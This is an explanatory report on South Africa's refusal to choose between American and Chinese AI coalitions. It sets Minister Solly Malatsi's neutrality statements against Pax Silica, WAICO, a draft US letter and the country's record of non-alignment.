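# South Africa's refusal to choose between American and Chinese AI

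## What did Malatsi say, and what is an AI stack?

Solly Malatsi, South Africa's minister of communications and digital technologies, said in August 2026 that his country would not align itself with either the United States or China on artificial intelligence (AI). TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported the statement on 5 August in van Rooyen's *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (2026), which it billed as an exclusive. A few hours later the website iAfrica published Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side Between US and Chinese AI* (2026), which gave TechCentral as its source, so both reports rely on a single exchange between the minister and TechCentral.

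American and Chinese companies make most of the world's advanced AI, and both governments have been recruiting partners. The United States has Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains from December 2025. China initiated the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. South Africa was one of the 29 countries that founded WAICO in July 2026, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an analysis from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). Malatsi declined to take sides a few weeks after his government joined the Chinese-initiated organisation.

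Malatsi is an unusual person to speak for South Africa on this matter because he belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA). The DA was in opposition to the African National Congress (ANC) until 2024, when the ANC lost its majority and the two parties entered a coalition, the Government of National Unity. President Cyril Ramaphosa, who leads the ANC, appointed Malatsi on 30 June 2024. TechCentral noted at the time that he was the first communications minister from outside the ANC since the end of apartheid. Fourteen people had held the post permanently since 1994, and Malatsi has lasted longer than that turnover would suggest. In November 2026 he was still in office and travelling with Ramaphosa's delegation to Silicon Valley, as Patel reported in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* (2026).

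His ministry, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), is responsible for leading the country's digital transformation through policy, according to Mzekandaba's *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy* (2025). The minister oversees the information and communications sector, including the telecoms regulator Icasa, the State IT Agency, the Post Office and the public broadcaster SABC. Other ministers are responsible for diplomacy, trade, mining and electricity, and, it seems, for at least part of AI diplomacy. Blade Nzimande, the science minister, travelled to China in July for the signing of the WAICO agreement, as the South African Government had announced in *Minister Blade Nzimande undertakes an official visit*.

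The DA said in its technology paper, which TechCentral summarised when Malatsi took office, that competition in an open market was the best route to low prices and consumer choice. That position gives Malatsi a commercial reason, separate from foreign policy, to want American and Chinese suppliers to bid against each other. He did not give that reason in his August answers, so the link is an inference.

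### The layers of an AI stack

The full headline of Whitehead's article contains the phrase "US and Chinese AI stacks". Engineers use "stack" to mean a set of technologies in which each layer depends on the one below. An AI stack is everything an AI service needs to work: energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, networks, models and applications. For example, when an office worker in Durban asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, the request relies on all of these layers.

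She sees only the application, which is the chat window. A bank's fraud checker and a clinic's transcription tool are also applications. This layer is the cheapest to enter because a small South African firm can build an application without owning any of the layers below it, by paying a model's developer each time a customer uses the product.

The application passes her contract to a model. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer has adjusted through training until the software can produce a useful continuation of a piece of text. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to it. Their customers remain dependent on them, since the developer can raise the price, retire a version or turn a customer away. Other developers publish the file. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it on their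 own or rented machines, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. However, a downloaded model does not improve unless somebody works on it, and its licence may restrict some uses. Developers also often keep the training data to themselves, which is why "open-weight" is more accurate than the more common term "open source".

Most organisations run AI models in a data centre that belongs to someone else. A data centre is a building full of servers, with cooling and backup power. Renting out those servers is called cloud computing, and the largest cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, wrote that South Africa has the largest data-centre market in Africa, and relationships with hyperscalers that give it more bargaining power as a buyer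 than most African states can expect. But a company in Seattle can still decide who may use a server in Johannesburg, and on what terms. The producers' blurb for a podcast interview with Malatsi, iono.fm's *The Honourable Minister Solly Malatsi on AI, Starlink, and Digital Sovereignty*, describes the infrastructure of the digital economy as "largely owned elsewhere", though this is their phrase and not Malatsi's.

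The servers contain chips that can do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which AI models require. People in the industry call this processing power compute. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and few companies can afford it. Running a finished model takes far less compute for each request, but the need is continuous and grows with every new user. A country that never trains a large model of its own will still need compute to run models, whether it buys the chips or rents them.

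The chips in a data centre need megawatts of electricity. They also need a network of fibre, undersea cables and mobile masts to carry the contract from Durban and bring the summary back. Malatsi has the most direct authority over the network, through telecoms policy and the bodies he oversees. He has much less say over power and almost none over chips, which South Africa imports. SAIIA argued that recent declarations and new organisations on AI, including WAICO, have opened space for alternative rules, but that none of them "has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt".

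People speak of an American stack and a Chinese one because those are the two countries whose companies are active at nearly every layer. On the American side, Nvidia designs the chips, the hyperscalers rent them out, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the models. On the Chinese side, Huawei makes AI chips and network equipment, while Alibaba runs a large cloud business and develops the open-weight Qwen models. Neither stack is purely national. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips, for example. But politics has reinforced the national labels. TechCentral reported that Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state behind Pax Silica, presents the declaration as a way for aligned partners to build the whole AI ecosystem together, from energy and minerals up to models. In Africa, the two stacks also differ in who sells them. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in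 Africa*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, contrasts China, whose government has long made AI expansion on the continent a priority, with the United States, whose private companies are prominent in its presence there.

Commentators disagree about whether a buyer must take one stack whole. Rowen Pillai, who runs a technology company, thinks the choice is becoming harder to avoid. In *Africa's AI future dangles on a US-China tightrope*, Pillai (2026) described two ecosystems that are becoming less compatible, which makes picking a supplier a geopolitical decision as well as a technical one. Khalid (2026), a columnist in the Mail & Guardian, took nearly the opposite view later in August. *Open source ecosystems defeat Washington's attempts at technological partition* argued that developers who adopt freely available models such as Qwen are already undoing the attempt to divide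 the world in two.

Both are opinion pieces, and they are probably right about different layers. Khalid has the better case at the model layer. A Johannesburg company can download Qwen, run it on Nvidia chips rented from Microsoft, and sell the result to a local bank, and it would be hard to say whose stack the bank is using. Pillai's worry has more force at the compute layer, because chips can't be downloaded as models can, and software tuned for one maker's chips takes work to move to another's. A government that wants to avoid choosing will find this easy with models and much harder with compute.

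### The answers of 20 August

Two weeks after the first article, TechCentral published further answers from Malatsi under the headline *South Africa's AI neutrality has not yet been tested*. In between, on 17 August, TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world's AI alliances* (2026) had described a draft letter in which the US State Department warned 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese coalitions. South Africa was not one of the 35, but its membership of WAICO made the warning hard to ignore, and TechCentral now asked Malatsi about Pax Silica by name.

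Malatsi would not confirm that Washington had approached South Africa about joining. TechCentral took him to be indicating that it had not, which is the most likely reading, since no African country is among the declaration's 24 signatories. He spoke conditionally throughout ("should we be approached"), as a minister might if his government had received no invitation, or if he had heard informal soundings and preferred to keep them private.

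He said that if an invitation did come, the government would consider it "on its merits and through the correct diplomatic processes". He applied the same test to any multilateral declaration or collaboration, whoever proposed it. Taken literally, this leaves South Africa free to sign Pax Silica one day, just as it was free to help found WAICO.

He was also unpersuaded that staying outside might lose the country investment. TechCentral had pointed out that South Africa mines much of the world's platinum and manganese but has no part in the arrangement that may steer money towards such minerals. Malatsi replied that investment by global technology companies, together with South Africa's existing partnerships, "exhibits confidence in our current strategies". This is rather weak evidence. Companies build data centres where they expect customers, and can do so without any view of the host government's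 diplomacy. Money they committed before anyone tied chips or capital to membership of a bloc is also a poor guide to where they would invest afterwards.

The most pointed question was how neutrality would protect South Africa's access to advanced chips if that access came to depend on export licences and trusted-partner schemes to which the country does not belong. Malatsi answered, "Neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers", and added that the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best available technology. His answer does not explain how neutrality would protect that access. Neutrality can keep South Africa from limiting its own options, for instance by giving up Chinese suppliers to please Washington, but American officials could still refuse a chip licence.

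Finally, TechCentral asked which department leads on the government's position and whether the cabinet had discussed Pax Silica. Malatsi answered neither question. He said any request would get attention "at the appropriate level". He may simply have been cautious, but the questions were reasonable, since one minister was speaking about neutrality while another was travelling to sign up to WAICO.

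The headlines seem slightly firmer than Malatsi's answers. Whitehead's "Will Not Pick a Side" is a promise about the future. The closest quote from Malatsi that TechCentral published on 20 August, taken from an earlier conversation, is that South Africa "is not choosing sides", which describes the present. In the same passage he played down WAICO as carrying no binding commitments. The claim that he "stakes" the country's AI future on neutrality also comes from the headline. It suggests a gamble, whereas Malatsi talks as though neutrality were the safe course. He doesn't use the word "stacks" in any of his quoted answers, but he does use "neutrality", which is slightly awkward for a South African minister because the foreign ministry, DIRCO, insists that the country's policy of non-alignment "must not be conflated with neutrality".

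### Standing in government policy

South Africa has not adopted an AI policy, so the position is not part of one. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the cabinet had approved a draft only for public comment, and Malatsi withdrew it in April 2026 after his department confirmed that the draft's reference list contained fictitious sources. A new version is due to go to the cabinet by March 2027 and then out for public comment, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026).

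Until then, neutrality on AI rests on what one minister, Malatsi, has told journalists and, more loosely, on the older doctrine of non-alignment. His statements carry some weight because his department is responsible for the policy, but they bind nobody. Another minister could sign an agreement that conflicts with them, and a successor could drop the position without repealing anything. Parliament is not much better informed than the newspapers. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in late November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them on it.

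## What are the American and Chinese coalitions?

"Pax Silica" is the name of one declaration and the initiative around it, though journalists often use it for all American efforts to gather partners on AI. The US government has also gathered signatures for a broader statement of aims, signed another declaration with nine partners in November 2026, and set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. China has a single organisation, WAICO.

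| Arrangement | Began | What it is | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI export programme | 2025 | A Commerce Department scheme for selling complete AI packages abroad | American companies and foreign customers |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | A non-binding declaration on AI supply chains | 24 signatories by August 2026, none of them African |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 25 June 2026 | A non-binding statement of aims on AI policy | 35 signatories, not including South Africa |
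| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | An intergovernmental organisation | 29 founding members, about ten of them African, including South Africa |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | A follow-up to Pax Silica on protecting technology and infrastructure | The United States and nine partners |

### The Pax Silica Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, which reprinted the declaration in full, also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the first signatories, but these two seem to have attended the summit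 and signed later.

The declaration fits on two pages. Its signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek, but they do not promise to do anything specific by a set date. The text has no secretariat, budget, membership fee or procedure for leaving. A government that ignored it might well annoy the United States but would break no law, because the declaration is political.

Most of the declaration is about business. The signatories want to form partnerships at every layer of the AI stack, from refining minerals to running applications, and to bring in private capital. The nearest thing to a benefit is their statement that they "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. "Endeavor" is weak wording for a diplomatic text, and the declaration does not define a trusted partner.

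Some passages are plainly about China, though they don't name it. The signatories think it important to coordinate how they enforce their rules protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They intend to take complementary action, where appropriate, against the "non-market policies" of third countries, a phrase American officials tend to use for Chinese state subsidies. They also "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", including cables and data centres, that such countries do not control. This last aim would be awkward for South Africa, whose mobile operators have long bought equipment from Huawei.

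However, the declaration contains nothing about membership of other organisations. A country could sign it and then join a Chinese-led body without contradicting it, as Kazakhstan did within three weeks.

There also seems to be more than one version of the text. The Lithuanian government's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a briefing note dated 28 August, sets out a proposal for Lithuania to join. The version put to ministers, in the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, is milder than the one from December. It omits the tribute to President Trump, the mention of countries of concern, and the word "only" from the passage on trusted networks. Signatories now aim to reduce "excessive" dependencies instead of "coercive" ones. If other European governments signed the same wording, as they may have, then Washington has been willing to let partners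 soften the declaration, and a South African government that wanted to sign could ask for the same.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly at a second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, as recorded in its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By then, the members also included India, Germany, Argentina, the Philippines, Qatar and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

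Sources give different totals for Pax Silica. TechCentral gave 24 signatories in August, including the EU but no African country, while ITIF gave 25. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank ORF America, Bean counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The totals probably differ partly because the sources treat the EU and Taiwan differently, and Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

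A country's absence from the list is not necessarily a snub. Bean noted that critics also complain that Canada and Mexico, the United States' neighbours, are missing, and Canada had been a guest at the first summit.

### What have the signatories received?

Helberg, the official behind Pax Silica, described it at the June summit as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). It has taken some action, but most of its projects are at an early stage and the sums are uncertain.

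The best-known offer is money for minerals. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for critical minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains. It said it would work with Congress to allocate the $250 million, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Months later, Bureaucracy Times, a site that covers US federal agencies, could not establish from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

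TechCentral's worry that South Africa may miss out on such money is reasonable, since Washington clearly wants to steer mineral investment towards its partners. But South Africa has not yet lost any identifiable money, and $250 million is not a large sum in an industry where a single new mine can cost more than $1 billion.

A cargo scheme is slightly further along. In June Helberg announced Pax Pass, a platform to speed shipments of valuable AI hardware, starting in Panama. In August the State Department invited bids for the Silicon Highway, which appears to be the same system under another name. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and process qualifying cargo faster. Bidders had eight days to apply for awards of up to $50 million each, although the public listing put the programme's estimated total funding at $0. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had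 not been able to confirm that anyone had won an award.

The Philippines has agreed to a much larger project, an industrial and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The site would cover roughly as much land as 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, cited government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Opponents also fear the hub will strain the electricity supply and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have joined protests. If South Africa accepted a similar project, its government would have to answer similar questions about water and power.

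In November 2026 part of the group signed a new declaration at a retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and the knowledge needed to make them, as well as critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. Bureaucracy Times pointed out that they left open how they would carry any of this out.

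The San Francisco group could become an inner circle of countries that have chips, capital or close security ties with Washington. Kazakhstan is not in it, but neither are most of the European signatories, so it is too early to treat a country's absence as a punishment.

### The AI Opportunity Statement and the export programme

The AI Opportunity Statement dates from the same June summit as the Pax Silica Declaration, which is one reason people confuse the two. Its official text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, meaning rules that make it easier for companies to test and deploy AI. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want venture capital and data-centre investment to move more freely between their countries. They support both open and closed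 models.

The Statement includes no fund, promise of chips or reference to countries of concern. It includes a plan to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", so Washington apparently hopes some signatories will help sell the technology as well as buy it. Reuters described the signatories' agreement with the United States as symbolic.

Signing the Statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, but even governments have confused the two. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) that Estonia had become an observer in Pax Silica and had signed the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", by which it almost certainly meant the Statement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that Pax Silica had 35 members, but that is the number of countries that signed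 the Statement, including Bahrain, which had not joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and also signed the Statement, and the Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) correctly lists two separate documents.

South Africa has signed neither the Statement nor the Declaration. Staying out of the Statement means giving up a symbolic association with American views on regulation, but staying out of the Declaration may exclude it from projects and investment deals that the State Department is trying to arrange, if they materialise.

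The Commerce Department runs the export programme, which has no member governments. The programme carries out a proposal in the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. It aims to offer foreign customers a complete American stack, so that they do not have to assemble one from several countries' suppliers.

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* says the two efforts are linked through "concierge" services, which will help Pax Silica signatories acquire American AI products. It criticises this link for not going nearly as far as it logically could. This is mildly good news for South Africa, because if membership mainly brings help with buying, a country outside Pax Silica can still be a customer. The US government would still decide on export licences for advanced chips.

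American officials present these packages as a form of independence. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an account of a February summit, combines "the rejection of global governance" with the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". The argument is presumably that a country with its own data centres and models, even American-made ones, has more control than a country that waits for international rules. But digital sovereignty also includes the ability to change suppliers, and a customer who buys every layer from one country's companies may find switching harder than one who buys from several countries.

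### WAICO

Global governance is central to China's own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For the next year no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Then, on 16 July 2026, the eve of the next conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended, but WAICO is independent of the UN.

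The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and ten African countries. TechCentral put the African membership at roughly ten, about a third of the total. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reported that the innovation ministry of Ethiopia, one of the African founders, said membership reflected the country's commitment to AI and digital transformation. TNW cited analysts who see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process. That description fits most of the known members, though Russia is an odd case.

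The terms the 29 countries agreed to are harder to establish than those of Pax Silica, because official Chinese accounts summarise the agreement without reproducing it. According to People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, try to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and take a "people-centered approach". Its members also commit to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", a stock phrase that Chinese diplomats also use for the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) has nearly the same wording and adds nothing of substance.

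These summaries leave out how the organisation will work. An international organisation normally has an assembly of its members, a smaller executive body and a secretariat. Its founding treaty normally sets out how members vote, who pays and how much, how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, and how a member can leave. The official accounts of WAICO cover none of this, and they give no budget or date of entry into force.

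South Africa's influence in WAICO will depend on the organization's voting rules, funding and staffing. If WAICO works by consensus, South Africa could block decisions. Under majority rule, ten African members voting together would also have real influence. But if China pays for nearly everything and supplies the staff, as it easily might as host and initiator, the formal votes could matter less than the choice of projects.

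States usually sign a treaty first and become bound by it only once they ratify it. South Africa's constitution requires both houses of Parliament to approve most international agreements before they bind the country, with an exception for technical, administrative or executive ones. South Africa may therefore be a founding member of WAICO that still needs Parliament's approval, depending on how the government classifies the agreement.

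The published summaries are consistent with Malatsi's remark that WAICO carries no binding commitments, since they list aims but no specific duties. But an agreement that creates an international organisation is ordinarily a treaty, and members commonly have to pay contributions and grant the organisation certain legal privileges. Pax Silica could not impose such duties in its present form. South Africa has signed the arrangement with the firmer legal form, though it may turn out to require very little.

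Chinese officials have not published a list of what members will receive either. Xi Jinping used the launch to promote China's open-weight models, according to the Reuters report that TechCentral carried in August. At a UN meeting shortly before the signing, China had presented its low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The models are attractive, but anyone can download them without joining WAICO, so training seems a likelier benefit of membership. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their AI skills and institutions, and it could do the same through WAICO. A say in any standards the organisation produces would also have some value if other countries adopt them.

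### The draft letter

For about a month after the signing in Shanghai, neither power publicly told countries they could not belong to both groups. Then Reuters obtained the State Department's draft letter. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) dates the Reuters report to 14 August, three days before TechCentral republished it.

The State Department had addressed the letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Its officials threatened to remove any country that signed up to Beijing's framework from the American coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. They called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. They did not name China, but an unnamed US official told Reuters that a country could hardly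 present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

The condition is not in the Declaration, though TechCentral later printed the letter's words as if they came from there, so Washington would be adding it after governments had signed. It could probably do so without much legal difficulty, because Pax Silica has no membership rules and the State Department could stop inviting a country. The choice of addressees is a little odd, since Bahrain and others had signed the Statement but not the Declaration. For them, the letter would have been advance notice of a condition for joining.

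China replied twice in August. Its embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances". On 19 August the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China "firmly opposes taking sides and camp-based confrontation", and that "all countries have the right to choose their cooperation partners". China gives up little by saying this, because it gains when American partners join WAICO as well and so has no need to demand exclusivity. Lin's wording is close to what a non-aligned government might say. After the November declaration, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a sharper article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

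By early December there was no public sign that the State Department had sent the letter, revised it or removed anyone. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department intended to send it or whether officials would change it first. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates the drafting to June, possibly confusing it with the month when governments signed the Statement. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported that Washington was signalling that a country might not be able to be on both sides. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both initiatives, and on 22 October RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* still described it as a member of both.

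The letter was not addressed to South Africa, which had no membership for the State Department to revoke. The draft matters to South Africa mainly because it shows the terms of a possible invitation to Pax Silica. If Washington did invite South Africa and kept to the draft's position, the country would have to leave WAICO to accept, so Malatsi could not keep his promise to consider the invitation purely on its merits.

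## Does joining the Chinese-led body contradict non-alignment?

A non-aligned state refuses to join a great power's bloc, but it can still take positions, criticise one side and work closely with the other. A neutral state, by contrast, takes no part in a dispute. In international law, neutrality mainly concerns war, where a neutral government may not arm the warring sides or let their troops cross its territory. In everyday use it means even-handedness. Non-alignment dates from the Cold War, when many newly independent countries declined to join either the American or the Soviet alliance. Some of them founded the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. It now has 120 members, including South Africa, which joined in 1994.

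It is hard to call a country neutral when it has joined one side's organisation, WAICO, and not the other's. But membership is a problem for non-alignment only if it ties the country to China's camp.

In *How non-alignment shapes South Africa's foreign policy in a multipolar world*, foreign minister Ronald Lamola (2025) defined the policy as "strategic independence". He wrote that South Africa deals with all partners, decides case by case according to its constitution and international law, and refuses "bloc allegiance". One of his examples was the Hague Group, which South Africa co-chairs and whose members coordinate legal and diplomatic measures over the war in Gaza. This position is not neutral, but it counts as non-aligned on Lamola's definition because South Africa reached it by its own judgement rather than adopting it from a great power.

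### The statement of 25 June

DIRCO published its line that non-alignment "must not be conflated with neutrality" on 25 June 2026, three weeks before the signing of the WAICO agreement. It was responding to a complaint about diplomatic visits, not AI. The US ambassador, Leo Brent Bozell III, had complained on X that South Africa was warmly welcoming Iran's deputy foreign minister while its own deputy president, Paul Mashatile, was in Beijing. "Pretoria calls this 'non-alignment'. We call it what it is: a choice," he wrote. *Pretoria pushes back against US criticism on diplomatic engagements* (Shomolekae, 2026) quotes the post in full. Eastleigh Voice's *US envoy challenges South Africa's non-alignment as China defends Pretoria's foreign policy* dates it to Wednesday, the day before DIRCO replied. Washington happened to be hosting the second Pax Silica summit when the reply came out.

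DIRCO said that South Africa would not let others pressure it into taking sides and reserved the right to build relations with any country. It also pointed out that the United States itself deals with Iran and China. The point about Iran had some merit, since Washington had just signed a memorandum of understanding with Tehran, which Lamola had welcomed the week before. But this doesn't really answer Bozell, because the United States does not call itself non-aligned, and he was objecting to the label as much as to the meetings.

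DIRCO had distinguished non-alignment from neutrality before. In 2023 its head of public diplomacy, Clayson Monyela, said of the war in Ukraine that "we are not neutral", and that a neutral country would be "oblivious to the suffering of people", according to African Insider. Chrispin Phiri, DIRCO's spokesman in 2026, put it more mildly, explaining that a non-aligned country is not indifferent to world events, Channel Africa reported. Both men treated neutrality as a kind of indifference, which explains why the ministry dislikes the word.

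Malatsi used the word anyway, eight weeks after the statement. He described a government that considers each offer on its merits, which is close to Lamola's "case by case", so he and DIRCO probably differ more in vocabulary than in policy. He may have taken the word from telecoms, where "technology neutrality" is the standard principle that regulators should not favour one kind of equipment over another. It is still harder to defend than DIRCO's term, because critics can fairly ask a neutral minister why his country belongs to only one of the two groups, and he cannot reply, as a non-aligned minister could, that he never promised equal distance.

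### Ukraine and Huawei

Two disputes from 2023 show how the government has applied the doctrine under pressure.

South Africa abstained from UN votes condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Western governments pressed it to change course. President Ramaphosa refused in an open letter from the Presidency, *South Africa will not take sides in a contest between global powers*. He wrote that South Africa would not be drawn into what he saw as, in effect, a contest between Russia and the West. He traced this attitude to the struggle against apartheid, whose leaders had sought support from both sides in the Cold War.

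Ramaphosa added that staying out "does not mean that we do not have a position". South Africa wanted negotiations, an early end to the fighting, and respect for the UN Charter, including the principle that states should not use force against each other's territory. Applying that principle to Ukraine would mean condemning Russia, which the letter does not do.

South Africa's conduct was harder to defend than its language. Its armed forces had exercised with those of Russia and China, and a Russian ship had docked in late 2022 at the Simon's Town naval base, where it allegedly took on arms. In his letter, Ramaphosa promised an independent inquiry under a retired judge, and he later said it had found no evidence that arms were loaded. Priyal Singh, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, argued in *Wheels come off South Africa's hollow version of non-alignment* that the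 government was ignoring Russian wrongdoing while blaming the United States and its allies for the war, which "simply cannot be squared" with its stated policy. Singh also wanted South Africa to voice its grievances with Washington openly while strengthening ties where the two countries' interests overlapped.

The Huawei dispute is closer to AI. American officials wanted other countries to remove the Chinese company's equipment from their telecoms networks because they feared Beijing could use it for spying or sabotage. Anil Sooklal, South Africa's ambassador to BRICS (the group it then formed with Brazil, Russia, India and China), told a university audience in 2023 that there had been "tremendous pressure on us from the US to stop using the Huawei network". He said South Africa would not give in, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Africa resists 'tremendous' US pressure to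 ban China's Huawei*.

This is the most convincing example of non-alignment because South Africa kept Huawei as a supplier without giving up any other. Its mobile operators could still buy from Ericsson or Nokia. But the decision also suited China, South Africa's largest trading partner, so it is weak evidence of how the government would respond if Beijing asked it to drop an American company. Relations with Huawei have since grown closer. The science department signed a letter of intent with the company in 2025, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026).

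South Africa went further with WAICO than it had over Ukraine or Huawei. In those cases it turned down requests to act against Russia or China, but in July 2026 it accepted a Chinese invitation to help create the organisation.

### The case that South Africa has already chosen

South Africa is a founder of the Chinese-initiated organisation and is not part of the American one. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, described the two as "competing world orders". If that is right, helping to found one looks a lot like the bloc allegiance that Lamola says South Africa refuses.

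The government also took an active part in WAICO. SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026) reported that Blade Nzimande, the science minister, thanked China for the invitation to the organisation's launch and called Xi Jinping's opening speech deeply insightful. He also committed to helping make the organisation operational, which was more substantial than these courtesies because it implies work after the ceremony.

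Others see WAICO's founding as part of a pattern. van Nieuwkerk (2025), in *Striving to Excel*, a country report for Harvard's Belfer Center, called South African policy non-aligned but added that it "prioritizes relations with the BRICS alliance under the leadership of China". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, was harsher in *Beyond the Supply Chain* (2026), published in the month of the signing. It described China's engagement with Africa as a zero-sum game and South Africa as increasingly integrated into a strategy that puts Chinese interests first. That judgement covers the whole relationship, including trade and minerals, to which WAICO is a small addition.

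WAICO does not appear to be a bloc, which weakens the argument that joining it contradicts non-alignment. Blocs usually expect some loyalty, and there is no sign that WAICO asks its members to avoid American technology or partners. Its founders include Brazil and Indonesia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Iran signed the agreement on 31 July. Vietnam has a long-running territorial dispute with China, so it would be strange to conclude that it has joined China's camp. Iran's signature, however, can only make the organisation look worse in Washington.

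### How well do the replies hold up?

Malatsi answered that WAICO carries no binding commitments, according to TechCentral. This is only partly convincing. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the founding agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a regional communications body that includes several of the founders, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions.

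A country that joins such an organisation may have very few obligations at first and more once the Council starts work. Malatsi could still be right, since international technical standards are usually voluntary, though it is unclear whether a member could ignore a Council decision it disliked. But "no binding commitments" describes the agreement's aims better than it describes a standing body that can make decisions.

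A more basic problem with this reply is that the Pax Silica Declaration isn't binding either. If a country takes sides only when it accepts legal duties, South Africa could sign the American text and remain neutral, so the reply doesn't justify being in one group and not the other. Political alignment also seldom depends on legal duties. BRICS has no founding treaty, yet van Nieuwkerk placed it at the centre of South African foreign policy.

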